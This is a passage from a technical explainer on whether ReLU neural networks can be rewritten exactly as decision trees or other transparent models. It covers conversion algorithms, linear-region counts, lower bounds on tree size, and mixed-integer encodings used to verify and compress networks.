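Both units cannot be on together, because $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ cannot both be positive. Both are off only if neither is positive, which happens only when the two features are equal. Written out in full, the tree is:

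- Is $x_1 - x_2 > 0$?
  - Yes. Is $x_2 - x_1 > 0$?
    - Yes: no input arrives here.
    - No. Is $x_1 - x_2 > 1$? If yes, class 1. If no, class 0.
  - No. Is $x_2 - x_1 > 0$?
    - Yes. Is $x_2 - x_1 > 1$? If yes, class 1. If no, class 0.
    - No: class 0.

The input (3, 1.5) turns on only the first unit and scores 1.5, so it belongs to class 1. The input (2, 2.5) turns on only the second unit and scores 0.5, so it belongs to class 0.

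Much of this tree is unnecessary. The second test on the "yes" side always has the same result. On the "no" side, the second test only separates the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the class is 0 anyway. Without these two tests, three tests and four leaves remain. A smaller tree, with two tests and three leaves, first tests whether $x_1 - x_2 > 1$, then whether $x_2 - x_1 > 1$, and gives class 1 if either holds. No smaller tree works, because a single oblique test only cuts the plane into two halves, and class 1 lies on both sides of the middle strip.

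The smallest tree never tests whether a hidden unit is on. Like the exact tree for a forest, it gives the same outputs as the original model without following the same steps. The layer-by-layer recipe always produces a tree that agrees with the network, but that tree may not be the smallest.

Larger networks have impossible patterns too. Each path through the tree is a list of linear inequalities, and the path is impossible if no input satisfies all of them. Linear programming, a standard and fast method, can check whether any single path is possible. But $n$ hidden units have $2^n$ conceivable patterns, so there can be too many paths to check.

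### Exact conversions from 2020 to 2023

*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) presents an exact conversion algorithm, EC-DT, which turns a ReLU classifier into an oblique decision tree layer by layer. A second method, Extended C-Net, trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from the values in the last hidden layer, then uses the network's weights to translate the tree's tests into tests on the original features. EC-DT, which guarantees agreement with the network, had higher fidelity but produced larger trees than Extended C-Net. The paper lists a network's ability to approximate "highly non-linear functions" among the things that make it hard to interpret, although EC-DT can still convert a ReLU network exactly.

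Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, makes the boldest claim, that any network with any activation function has an exactly equivalent tree. (The activation function is the rule that turns a unit's weighted input into its output.) He also believes that the tree helps with the black-box nature of networks, and his best evidence is a toy network trained to compute $y = x^2$. It has four hidden units of a type called leaky ReLU, which multiply negative values by 0.3 instead of setting them to zero. The derivation still works, with 0.3 in place of 0 in the diagonal matrices. The full tree has 16 leaves. Many of its tests are redundant, such as a test of whether $x < 0.32$ on a branch where $x < -1.16$ already holds. After Aytekin removed these, five leaves remained:

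| Input | Network's output |
|---|---|
| $x < -1.16$ | $-3.67x - 3.22$ |
| $-1.16$ to $0.11$ | $-1.00x - 0.12$ |
| $0.11$ to $0.32$ | $2.37x - 0.50$ |
| $0.32$ to $1$ | $0.55x + 0.09$ |
| $x > 1$ | $3.47x - 2.83$ |

This transparent model shows what the network got wrong. Aytekin points out that the boundaries are not symmetric around zero, so the network has not learned that $x$ and $-x$ have the same square. He also notes that the two outer formulas continue forever, so the errors grow outside the training range. At $x = 10$ the network outputs about 32 instead of 100. The table also shows that the output is negative near $x = 0.11$, although a square cannot be negative.

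But with a single input, every weighted sum is that input times a number, so every oblique test reduces to a plain threshold. Aytekin's second example, which also has four hidden units, takes two inputs and separates two interlocking half-moon shapes. Its tidied tree still has 15 tests, nearly all on weighted sums of both inputs, and Aytekin interprets it mainly through a coloured map of the plane, which can't be drawn for 20 inputs. He acknowledges that 64 units in the first layer alone would give $2^{64}$ branches, which is already intractable, though removing redundant tests would reduce that number. So the equivalence holds for both large and small ReLU networks, but his evidence for interpretability comes from networks with four hidden units.

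Aytekin also suggests removing leaves that no training example reaches and treating any input that would land there as invalid, if the application permits. This makes the tree smaller, but it no longer agrees with the network on every possible input.

The derivation extends to other kinds of layer. A convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, is also a matrix multiplication followed by ReLU. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, adds an identity matrix to the product. Aytekin says that a trained normalisation layer is linear and can therefore be folded into a neighbouring layer. This is true of batch normalisation, which after training rescales by fixed averages, but not of layer normalisation, the usual kind in language models, which divides by a quantity computed from each input.

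Schlüter and colleagues give the converted model a more compact form, called a typed affine decision structure. It has oblique tests and affine leaves, but branches can merge where they lead to the same result. The construction also removes any test whose outcome follows from earlier tests on the path. It always preserves the network's function, but the merging step is a heuristic and does not guarantee the smallest structure. One reason they give is that two tests derived from trained weights have practically no chance of coinciding. In forests (section 2), by contrast, the same thresholds often recur.

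Their structures also support arithmetic. To subtract one network from another, one attaches a copy of the second structure to each leaf of the first and subtracts the affine functions. If the result is zero everywhere, the networks are equivalent; otherwise, it shows exactly where they differ and by how much. For example, subtracting the simpler formula $x_1 - x_2$ from $|x_1 - x_2|$ gives zero where $x_1 \geq x_2$ and $2(x_2 - x_1)$ elsewhere. Software can use such a comparison even when the structures are far too large for a person to read. According to Schlüter and colleagues, the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the networks in the worst case.

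They describe the structures as being as accessible to people as decision trees. In a more cautious companion paper, *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*, Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023) say that fully explaining even a medium-sized network is well out of scope. They instead restrict the structure to a chosen region, such as all images within a small distance of a given handwritten digit. Within that region, it specifies every input that the network misclassifies, whereas a typical verification tool returns one counterexample. Even with this restriction, the method did not scale to full images, so they also trained networks on digits compressed to fewer features. The method could give reliable guarantees for those networks, which were slightly less accurate.

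### RENTT

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, November 2025) presents RENTT, the most recent of these constructions. The algorithm runs every supplied example through the network, records the activation patterns that occur, and builds branches only for those patterns, which avoids covering all $2^n$ conceivable ones. Each example follows one path, so the tree cannot have more paths than examples, however many units the network has.

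Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with EC-DT, an algorithm from 2020, on three small classification datasets, using networks of increasing size. They fitted a power law to the running times for the larger networks. RENTT's running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power 1.3 to 1.5, and EC-DT's to the power 19. Doubling the number of units would multiply RENTT's time by less than three and EC-DT's by about half a million. Memory use grew with exponents of 1.7 to 1.9 for RENTT and about 8.6 for EC-DT.

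They also extrapolate from the fitted lines to 10,000 hidden units, which gives between 3 and 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory for RENTT, against more than $10^{49}$ years for EC-DT. The fitted curve for EC-DT is probably the wrong shape, because the number of conceivable patterns doubles with each unit, and a power law fitted to a few small networks cannot capture that growth. The RENTT figures are more plausible, but they are extrapolated in the same way.

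The trees it did build varied widely in size. For eight datasets and test functions, networks with 12 hidden units gave trees of 39 to 398 nodes, compared with 4,096 paths in a full tree. A network with 96 hidden units, trained to predict the type of forest on a patch of land from 54 features, gave a tree of 7,638,684 nodes. Even the smallest trees were larger than necessary. The 39-node tree came from a network trained to compute $|x|$, which needs only one test and two leaves.

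The network and the tree had the same accuracy in every comparison, as expected. But Monke and colleagues built the trees using both the training and the test data, so each tree had a path for every example it was tested on. A new input can have a pattern that none of those examples had, and the tree then has no path for it. Suppose someone ran RENTT on the two-unit network with examples that all had $x_1 > x_2$. The tree would contain only the branch for the first unit, so it would have no path for an input such as (1, 3).

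So a RENTT tree is not faithful as it stands, but it offers more than agreement on a sample. Each leaf is correct for every input with that leaf's pattern, including inputs outside the sample. Where a branch is missing, the tree gives no answer, so the gap is at least visible, whereas the one-test tree for the lender in section 1 gave a wrong answer with no sign of error. Monke and colleagues say that missing branches can be added when a new pattern turns up, but this requires keeping the original network, so the tree has not replaced it. Removing only the impossible patterns would give a tree that covers every input, but it would take much more time and memory.

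Monke and colleagues consider these trees too complex for people to read, because each test involves many features. They instead use the coefficients in the leaves to calculate how much each feature contributes to an output. For the $|x|$ network, this correctly gives a weight of −1 below zero and 1 above it. On some tasks, they found that a network with non-linear units converted to a tree with a single linear formula, which suggests that the network was more complicated than the data required. This result is another reason not to infer from a network's architecture that its function is highly non-linear.

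Monke and colleagues also used the trees to check popular explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate the importance of features by feeding a model altered versions of a case. A network and its exact tree compute the same function, so such a method should give the same result for both, apart from random variation. On classification tasks, the results often differed by more than 200%. They see this mainly as a weakness of the explanation methods. The trees' missing branches might also be partly responsible, since an altered case can easily have a pattern that no real example had.

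### Units with a curved response

The equivalence depends on the units being piecewise linear, so that their response consists of a finite number of straight segments. ReLU has two. Smooth functions do not meet this condition. Older networks often use the sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. Many language models use GELU or similar functions, which look like ReLU with the corner rounded off.

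No finite tree with affine leaves can exactly reproduce a sigmoid or GELU unit. If a finite number of leaves covers the whole input space, at least one must cover a solid region, not just a line or a point. The tree's output is affine throughout that region, but a sigmoid or GELU curve is not straight over any interval. A whole network of these units cannot be affine in one region and curved in another, so a finite tree can match it exactly only if the network's output is affine everywhere.

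Aytekin applies his claim to "any activation function" by treating a smooth curve as infinitely many straight segments, which produces an infinitely wide tree even for one unit. He concedes that this may not be useful. Nobody could write down such a tree, so in practice his result covers only piecewise-linear networks.

In a classification network, a smooth function at the output does not prevent exact conversion to a tree. A sigmoid applied to the final score is above 0.5 exactly when the score is above zero, so the tree can test the score directly. Networks with smooth hidden units can also be converted exactly in special cases. For example, a network that outputs class 1 when $\sigma(x_1) + \sigma(x_2) > 1$ is equivalent to the single test $x_1 + x_2 > 0$. If the threshold is 1.2 instead, the boundary between the classes is a curve, and no finite number of oblique tests can reproduce it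 exactly.

Multiplication causes a similar problem. Some networks, such as long short-term memory networks, multiply the outputs of two layers. Villani and McBurney show that, even if every unit in such a network is a ReLU, fixing the activation pattern leaves products of features in the formula, so the pieces are no longer affine.

One can replace each smooth activation function with a few straight segments, then convert the modified network into a tree. The tree matches the modified network exactly but only approximates the original. More segments improve the approximation but make the tree much larger, because a unit with $r$ segments can split each branch $r$ ways. For 12 units, two segments each give at most 4,096 paths, and ten segments each give up to a trillion.

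Such an approximation can still come with a proof. If the modified network's score is always within $\varepsilon$ of the original's, the two give the same class wherever the original score is more than $\varepsilon$ away from the threshold. Step 3 of the argument is therefore correct that smooth networks generally cannot be rewritten exactly as a finite tree of this kind, but this does not mean that every alternative lacks a guarantee.

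### Slanted boundaries

Trees that test one feature at a time, like those in section 2, are called axis-aligned. Monke and colleagues remark that a tree has to combine features in its tests to represent a network accurately, and a short argument shows why.

No finite axis-aligned tree can exactly reproduce a network with the boundary $x_1 - x_2 = 1$ from the two-unit example. Such a tree has finitely many thresholds, and each meets the slanted line at only one point, so some point on the line lies on none of them. No threshold cuts a small enough box around that point, so the tree gives every input in the box the same class. But the line runs through the box, and the network gives class 1 on one side and class 0 on the other. The tree is therefore wrong somewhere in the box, and adding more thresholds only makes the box smaller.

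An axis-aligned tree can approximate the line with a staircase. In the unit square where $x_1$ runs from 1 to 2 and $x_2$ from 0 to 1, the boundary is the diagonal. The best staircase of $n$ equal steps misclassifies $1/(4n)$ of the square. For inputs spread evenly over the square, ten steps give a fidelity of 97.5% and 100 steps give 99.75%, but no finite number of steps gives 100%.

The argument requires continuous inputs. If every feature can take only a finite number of values, a faithful axis-aligned tree always exists, since in the worst case it can give each possible input its own leaf. For example, where income $a$ is above 40 and debt $b$ is above 90, the lender's network from section 1 approves an application when $a > 10b - 860$, which is a slanted boundary. If the lender records both amounts in whole thousands and never considers debts above 100, a staircase with ten steps reproduces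 that part exactly. It requires an income above 50 for a debt of 91, above 60 for a debt of 92, and so on. An oblique tree needs only one test there, which makes it clearer that each extra thousand of debt requires ten thousand more in income.

Networks with continuous inputs usually have slanted boundaries, because training rarely sets a weight to exactly zero. If "decision tree" means the kind that replaces a forest, step 3 is therefore true of nearly all such networks. The reason is the direction of their boundaries, not the non-linearity in step 1. The rule "class 1 if $x_1 - x_2 > 1$" is a linear classifier with no hidden units, yet no axis-aligned tree can reproduce it exactly. A forest is non-linear but can be rewritten exactly as an axis-aligned tree, because all its boundaries run parallel to the axes.

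If step 3 means that no exactly equivalent tree exists, it is false for ReLU networks, because a tree with oblique tests can match them exactly. Step 3 might still be true if it means that no equivalent tree is transparent. A person can follow an oblique test on income and debt, but a test in the forest-cover tree can combine up to 54 features, and that tree has more than seven million nodes.

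## Why is the exact version usually too large to read?

Even if a computer could instantly find the smallest faithful tree for any network, the tree might still be too large to read. This happened with the forests in section 2, where the search found the smallest trees for the breast-cancer data and they averaged 890 leaves. Size is therefore a separate obstacle from computation, because a faster search can't find a small tree when none exists.

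### Counting linear regions

A linear region is a connected part of the input space on which a ReLU network computes a single affine function. A tree that reproduces the network's score, not just its predicted class, needs at least one leaf for each distinct affine function, so the number of regions gives a rough first estimate of the tree's size.

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. To count the regions that ten lines can make, draw them one at a time. The tenth line crosses each of the other nine at most once. These crossings divide it into at most ten stretches, and each stretch cuts one existing region in two, so the tenth line adds at most ten regions. Starting from one undivided plane, the total is at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56. For $n$ hyperplanes in $d$ dimensions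 the maximum is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n}{j}$$

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) uses a 1975 result by the mathematician Thomas Zaslavsky to bound the number of activation patterns that can occur in a network with one hidden layer. With two inputs and ten hidden units, at least 968 of the 1,024 conceivable patterns are impossible.

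With more inputs, more patterns are possible. Twenty units can make at most 211 regions with two inputs, 616,666 with ten, and all 1,048,576 with 20. Examples that fit on a page have only one or two inputs, so they make exact conversion look much more manageable than it usually is.

### How depth multiplies regions

A layer that computes $|x|$ gives the same output for 3 and −3, so the later layers do the same thing to both. Montúfar and colleagues compare this to folding. If you fold a sheet of paper and cut through it, the cut appears in several places when you unfold the sheet.

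Two ReLU units are enough to fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretch it back to its original length:

$$g(x) = \max(0,\ 2x) - \max(0,\ 4x-2)$$

The function $g$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. Applying $g$ to its own output gives a graph with two peaks, and each further layer doubles the number of peaks. Ten such layers have 20 units and produce 1,024 straight pieces between 0 and 1. A single layer of 20 units can produce at most 21 pieces on the whole number line.

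This becomes a classifier if we assign class 1 when the final value is above ½. Each of the 1,024 pieces crosses ½ exactly once, so the class alternates over 1,025 intervals. With one input, each leaf of a decision tree can cover only one interval, so the smallest faithful tree has 1,025 leaves. Oblique tests don't help, because they combine features and there is only one here. With ten more layers of two units each, the tree would need over a million leaves.

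Montúfar and colleagues use folds like this, with more units and inputs, to prove a general lower bound. For $d$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units each, where $n$ is a multiple of $d$, some choice of weights gives at least this many regions:

$$\left(\frac{n}{d}\right)^{d(L-1)} \times \sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n}{j}$$

A network with two inputs and three layers of ten units can have 25 × 25 × 56 = 35,000 regions, compared with a maximum of 466 for a network also with two inputs but a single layer of 30 units.

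These weights were chosen by hand, and training might never find them. Montúfar and colleagues point out that small changes to the weights don't destroy any regions, so nearby networks have at least as many. But they concede that the probability of finding such a network may still be very small.

### How many regions ordinary networks have

Ordinary networks seem to have far fewer regions than the maximum. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) showed that in networks with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a curve through the input space grows only linearly with the number of units. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) bounded the expected number of regions in the input space itself, and for random starting weights the bound does not grow exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick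 say their theorem "strongly suggests" that similar bounds hold approximately throughout training, but they did not prove this.

More recent estimates are also far below the theoretical upper bound. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) reports about 7,060 regions for networks with a depth of four and a width of 128, compared with an upper bound of $4.36 \times 10^{15}$. At that width, increasing the depth from two to four raised the estimate by only 60%, while the upper bound grew by a factor of 66 million. Such estimates may be too low if they depend on trying out inputs, because small regions are easy to miss.

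None of this makes the exact version readable, because a count along a line can be modest even when the total is enormous. A straight line across a chessboard passes through at most 15 of the 64 squares, and on a ten-dimensional board with eight cells to a side, at most 71 of about a billion. The forest-cover network in section 3 is a useful check because it was trained. Its 96 hidden units allow about $8 \times 10^{28}$ patterns. Its tree covered only patterns that occurred in the data and still had 7.6 million nodes, which is a tiny fraction of the maximum but far too many to read.

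A classifier with thousands of regions might still have a small tree, because neighbouring regions often have the same class. Pan and Srikumar (2016) similarly note in *Expressiveness of Rectifier Networks* that the number of regions does not directly show how a network arrives at its predictions. Proving that a classifier has no small tree therefore requires looking at its outputs.

### Functions with no small tree

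The parity of $n$ bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. If a path in an axis-aligned tree skips a bit, flipping that bit changes the parity but the input still ends at the same leaf, so the tree is wrong for one of the two inputs. A tree that computes parity must therefore test all $n$ bits on every path, so each leaf receives exactly one input and the tree has $2^n$ leaves, which is 1,048,576 for 20 bits.

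A network needs only one hidden unit per bit to compute whether the number of 1s in its input is odd (Kumano and Akutsu, 2022, *Comparison of the Representational Power of Random Forests, Binary Decision Diagrams, and Neural Networks*). Unit $i$ checks whether at least $i$ of the bits are 1, and the output alternately adds and subtracts the results.

A majority vote is an even simpler function. With 21 bits, the output is 1 if at least 11 of them are 1. After a tree has read ten bits, the other 11 can still decide the vote either way, so every path must read at least 11. The tree therefore needs at least $2^{11}$, or 2,048, leaves.

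The true minimum is much higher. Consider two different inputs that each have exactly 11 ones. Some bit is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. If both inputs ended at the same leaf, the path to that leaf could not have tested that bit, so changing it to 0 in the first input would leave the input at the same leaf. But the first input would then have only 10 ones and belong to the other class. Every input with exactly 11 ones therefore needs its own leaf, and so does every input with exactly 10. Kumano and Akutsu use this argument in their proof, and for 21 bits it gives at least 2 × 352,716 = 705,432 leaves. A tree that reads the bits in order and stops as soon as one side has 11 votes has exactly that many leaves, so this is the minimum for a faithful axis-aligned tree.

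A single artificial neuron computes this vote by adding up the bits and comparing the total with 10.5. As with the slanted boundary in section 3, non-linearity can't explain why the tree is so large.

Forests have the same problem, because a forest of 21 trees, each with one split on a different bit, also computes the vote. *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes* (de Colnet and Marquis, 2023) uses the majority function to show that some small forests have no small equivalent tree. The vote also shows how badly pruning can fail. By Kumano and Akutsu's argument, a forest of three trees would need at least 1,682 leaves to compute it, while the 21 small trees have 42 in total.

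Both functions have small oblique trees. A single test on the sum of the bits gives the majority, and 21 tests on the same sum are enough for the parity of 21 bits. But other functions are out of reach even for oblique trees. Imagine that a lender looks at an applicant's $n$ bank accounts, ignores any that are overdrawn, and asks whether the rest hold more than one thousand dollars in total. With balances $x_i$ in thousands, the condition is

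$$\max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2) + \dots + \max(0, x_n) > 1$$

This is a network with one hidden layer and one unit per account. For two accounts, the condition holds exactly when $x_1 > 1$, or $x_2 > 1$, or $x_1 + x_2 > 1$. With $n$ accounts, there is one such inequality for every non-empty group of accounts, or $2^n - 1$ in total. Each group contributes a flat piece of the boundary between the classes, at points where the accounts in the group are positive and all the others are overdrawn. These pieces lie on different hyperplanes, and an oblique test cuts along only one hyperplane, so a faithful tree needs at least $2^n - 1$ tests, which is 2,097,151 for 21 accounts.

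Pan and Srikumar prove a closely related result about replacing ReLU units with step units, each of which performs one oblique test and outputs the result. For some networks of $n$ ReLU units with at least $n$ inputs, an equivalent network with one hidden layer needs $2^n - 1$ step units in that layer.

Non-linearity matters in the bank-account example, but it is mild, since each account's contribution bends only once, at zero. The rule is simple enough to explain in one sentence, even though its tree is huge.

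### Sharing and repetition

The network is smaller because it reuses results. It computes $\max(0, x_{21})$ once and uses the result whatever the other balances are. The layer-by-layer tree from section 3 has to repeat the test for whether the last account is overdrawn on every branch, and by then it has $2^{20}$ branches, one for each combination of overdrawn and not overdrawn among the other accounts.

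*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) measures this saving exactly. It uses a ReLU network with $M$ hidden units, one per layer, where each unit receives the original input and the outputs of all earlier units. The model outputs a fixed value for each activation pattern instead of a score. It is equivalent to an oblique tree of depth $M$ with $2^M$ leaves and $2^M - 1$ tests, so a network with 12 hidden units corresponds to a tree with 4,095 tests.

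The network can encode 4,095 tests with 12 units only because the tests are closely related. Each test's weights are a fixed set for its depth plus multiples of the weights used earlier on the same path. If two branches differ in only one earlier decision, their next tests differ by a multiple of that decision's weights. Someone who read the 4,095 tests one by one would see the same 12 sets of weights in different mixtures, but nothing in the tree marks the repetition. Most oblique trees don't have this regularity, so $M$ units can't encode every tree of depth $M$.

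The saving applies only to the tests. In the simplest version of the model, a table still lists an output for each of the $2^M$ patterns. Lee and Jaakkola replace this table with another function that they train, which is linear for their classification tasks.

Lee and Jaakkola tested the method on predicting the properties of molecules, with trees at most 12 levels deep. On a dataset of 41,127 molecules screened for activity against HIV, their model scored 0.728 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the best of three other ways of training a single tree scored 0.636. Their model also kept improving as the trees got deeper, whereas the other methods soon began to overfit, learning accidental patterns in the training data. They attribute this difference to the shared weights. If they are right, a tree with thousands of tests can be mostly repetition and contain little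 more information than a dozen units do.

### The price of a staircase

In section 3, the best staircase of $n$ steps along the diagonal of the unit square misclassified $1/(4n)$ of the area. The diagonal crosses each step in the middle and leaves two triangles on the wrong side. Each triangle has two sides of length $1/(2n)$ and an area of $1/(8n^2)$, so the $2n$ triangles have a total area of $1/(4n)$.

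For inputs spread evenly over the square, 99% fidelity takes 25 steps, which means 50 leaves if the tree handles each step as a separate column. For 99.9% fidelity, it takes 250 steps.

The number of steps needed rises steeply with the number of features. With three features and the boundary $x_3 = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ in the unit cube, the steps become square columns. Dividing each of the first two features into $m$ intervals gives $m^2$ columns and an error of $1/(6m)$. To reach 99% accuracy, $m$ must be at least 17, which gives 289 columns. With ten features, and a boundary where the tenth equals the average of the other nine, eight intervals on each of those nine are enough for 99%, but they produce $8^9$ columns, or about 134 million.

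With $d$ features, cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as many intervals on each of $d-1$ features, and so $10^{d-1}$ times as many columns. That is ten times as many on the square, where $d=2$, and a billion times as many with ten features. Real data are rarely spread evenly over the whole space, so a tree that only needs to match the network where the data lie can skip most of the columns, but it is then no longer faithful.

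### Other transparent forms

A tree is only one kind of transparent model, and some of the functions above are small in another form:

- A decision diagram can merge branches. For the majority vote, it only has to keep track of how many ones and zeros it has read so far.
- A rule set outputs class 1 if any of its rules applies, where each rule is a list of conditions on single features.
- An additive model gives each feature its own curve, adds up the values and compares the total with a threshold. A reader can look at one feature at a time.

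| | Majority of 21 bits | Parity of 21 bits | 21 bank accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis-aligned tree | 705,432 leaves | 2,097,152 leaves | impossible |
| Oblique tree | 1 test | at most 21 tests | at least 2,097,151 tests |
| Decision diagram with single-feature tests | at most 121 tests | at most 41 tests | impossible |
| Rule set | 352,716 rules | 1,048,576 rules | impossible |
| Additive model | 21 weights | impossible | 21 curves |

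The additive model fails on parity because the effect of each bit depends on the others. With two bits, the totals for 00 and 11 have the same sum as the totals for 01 and 10, so the first two totals can't both be below the threshold while the other two are both above it.

Rules do badly on both bit functions, and *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) proves more generally that for some forests, every equivalent rule set is vastly larger. An ordered rule list, in which the first rule that applies decides the output, can be shorter than a rule set, but it must also be very long to compute parity. Such a list can be rewritten as a weighted vote in which each rule has more weight than all the later ones together. De Colnet and Marquis cite a theorem that any weighted vote over rules of this kind needs at least $\tfrac14 (4/3)^{n/2}$ rules to compute the parity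 of $n$ bits, once $n$ is large enough. For 100 bits, the formula gives more than 400,000 rules.

From the same theorem they conclude that boosted tree ensembles need exponential size for parity. In the other direction, Kumano and Akutsu show that, on any finite set of inputs, every forest has an equivalent network of about the same size with two hidden layers. So networks can match forests at a similar size and compute some functions far more compactly. This gives some support to step 5 of the argument, which treats forests as the easier case. But the difference is in how much each can express at a given size, and forests also have the problem of exploding trees.

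Decision diagrams are small for both bit functions, but not for every function. De Colnet and Marquis show that some forests have no small equivalent in DNNF, a broad format that includes diagrams that test the features in one fixed order. In section 2, one forest of 15 trees had a diagram of 9.3 million nodes. It is less clear how large diagrams must be when they may test features in any order and more than once. Kumano and Akutsu leave open the problem of finding functions that have small networks but need exponentially large diagrams of this kind.

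For some slightly larger networks, no form in the table gives an exact version that is small enough to read. For example, a ReLU network with 44 hidden units can output class 1 exactly when an odd number of 21 yes-or-no answers are "yes" and the 21 bank accounts pass their test. The odd-number condition rules out an additive model, and the account test rules out every other form except an oblique tree with more than two million tests. A small diagram for the answers combined with an additive model for the accounts would be faithful and easy to read, but writing the function that way requires already knowing that it splits into those two parts.

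## Can an optimisation solver handle a neural network as it handles a forest?

A solver can represent a ReLU network exactly and, if the network is small enough, prove statements about every possible input. Step 2 of the argument is that an optimisation method cannot easily capture something as non-linear as a network. For ReLU networks, any such difficulty can only come from scale. The exact representation is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers for these problems can prove that an answer is the best possible or that no answer exists.

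### One ReLU unit as a set of linear constraints

A ReLU unit with weights $w$ and constant $b$ outputs $h = \max(0,\ w \cdot x + b)$. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, replace the maximum with linear constraints and a variable $z$, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off:

$$w \cdot x + b = h - g$$
$$0 \le h \le U z$$
$$0 \le g \le L (1 - z)$$
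$$z \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $g$ is the amount by which the weighted input falls below zero. The weighted input can never be above $U$ or below $-L$.

The first constraint splits the weighted input into a positive part and a shortfall. Alone, it would allow 30 to be split into 50 minus 20, which would give the wrong output. The next two constraints prevent this by making one part zero. If $z = 1$, then $g$ must be zero, so $h$ equals the weighted input, which is possible only if the weighted input is not negative. If $z = 0$, then $h$ must be zero and $g$ equals the shortfall, which is possible only if the weighted input is not positive. The last constraint rules out a unit that is partly on.

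The first unit of the lender's network from section 1 is $\max(0,\ a - 40)$. If incomes range from 0 to 200, its weighted input ranges from −40 to 160, so $U = 160$ and $L = 40$.

| Income $a$ | $z$ | $h$ | $g$ | Do the constraints allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 | 30 | 0 | yes |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | −30 | no, because $g$ is negative |
| 25 | 1 | −15 | 0 | no, because $h$ is negative |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 15 | yes |

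For each income, the constraints allow only the unit's actual output. At an income of exactly 40, $z$ can take either value, but the output is zero in both cases.

If $U$ were 100, the constraints would have no solution for incomes above 140, so the solver's proofs would not cover those applicants. Bounds that are too large keep the proofs valid but slow the solver. A solver usually starts by letting $z$ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy, and then tries 0 and 1 separately wherever it got a fraction. At an income of 40, a fractional $z$ allows any output up to 32 when the bounds are 160 and 40. If both bounds were 1,000, it would allow any output up to 500, and the solver would have many more false possibilities to eliminate. Serra and colleagues therefore compute the tightest bounds for one layer before moving to the next.

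Encoding a whole network takes one copy of these constraints for each hidden unit, with the outputs of each layer used as the inputs of the next. The values of $z$ together form the activation pattern. The encoding stays small even when the equivalent tree is large. For example, the 20-unit network in section 4, which folds an interval ten times, needs only 20 on/off variables, although its smallest faithful tree has 1,025 leaves.

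Serra and colleagues cite papers from 2017 to 2019 that used such encodings to find the range of a network's outputs, to search for small changes to an input that alter its class, and to build controllers. The encodings require limits on the inputs, since otherwise $U$ and $L$ might not exist, but this is rarely a problem. Pixel brightness has a fixed range, and a lender can specify the largest income and debt it will consider.

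### Checking a tree against a network

With this encoding, a solver can check whether a tree is faithful to a network. Each leaf of the tree covers the inputs that satisfy a list of linear conditions, whether the tests are axis-aligned or oblique. The solver adds those conditions to the network's constraints and searches for an input that the network classifies differently from the leaf. If it proves that no leaf has such an input, the tree is faithful within the chosen limits.

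The surrogate tree in section 1 approved every applicant with an income above 40. Suppose incomes are whole thousands up to 200 and debts go up to 100. For the "approve" leaf, the solver minimises the network's score over incomes of at least 41. The minimum is −99, at an income of 41 and a debt of 100, so the tree approves this applicant but the network refuses them. For the "refuse" leaf, the solver maximises the score over incomes of at most 40. The maximum is zero, which proves that the network also refuses everyone in that leaf.

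A person could do this check without a solver because the network has only two units. Checking a larger network is the same kind of problem with more variables, and the time a solver takes can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

### Making a network smaller without changing its outputs

Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam used the encoding to compress networks exactly. For each hidden unit, their algorithm finds the maximum and minimum of the unit's weighted input over all valid inputs to the network. If the maximum is below zero, the unit is always off and can be removed. If the minimum is above zero, the unit is always on and behaves as a linear function.

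If nobody with a debt above 90 may apply, the second unit in the lender's network is always off. Removing it leaves $s = \max(0,\ a-40)$, which gives every permitted applicant the same score as before.

Units that are always on can sometimes be merged. If one outputs $u = a + b$ and another in the same layer outputs $2a + 2b + 3$, the second output equals $2u + 3$, so the next layer can calculate it from $u$ and the second unit is unnecessary. If every unit in a layer is always on or always off, the layer can be absorbed into the next one.

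They tested the algorithm on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The networks had two hidden layers of 25, 50 or 100 units, and they trained 31 networks for each setting. Some of the training runs included a penalty on large weights. For the networks with 100 units per layer, the averages were:

| Penalty on weights | Accuracy | Units removed from first layer | Units removed from second layer | Share of hidden units removed |
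|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.00% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| small | 98.14% | 18.6 | 11.1 | 14.9% |
| five times larger | 97.14% | 36.7 | 24.9 | 30.8% |

The small penalty slightly improved accuracy and made the network compressible. Without a penalty, the algorithm removed nothing from any of the networks. All the compression came from removing units that were always off, rather than from merging units that were always on. The algorithm took about seven minutes on each of the larger networks.

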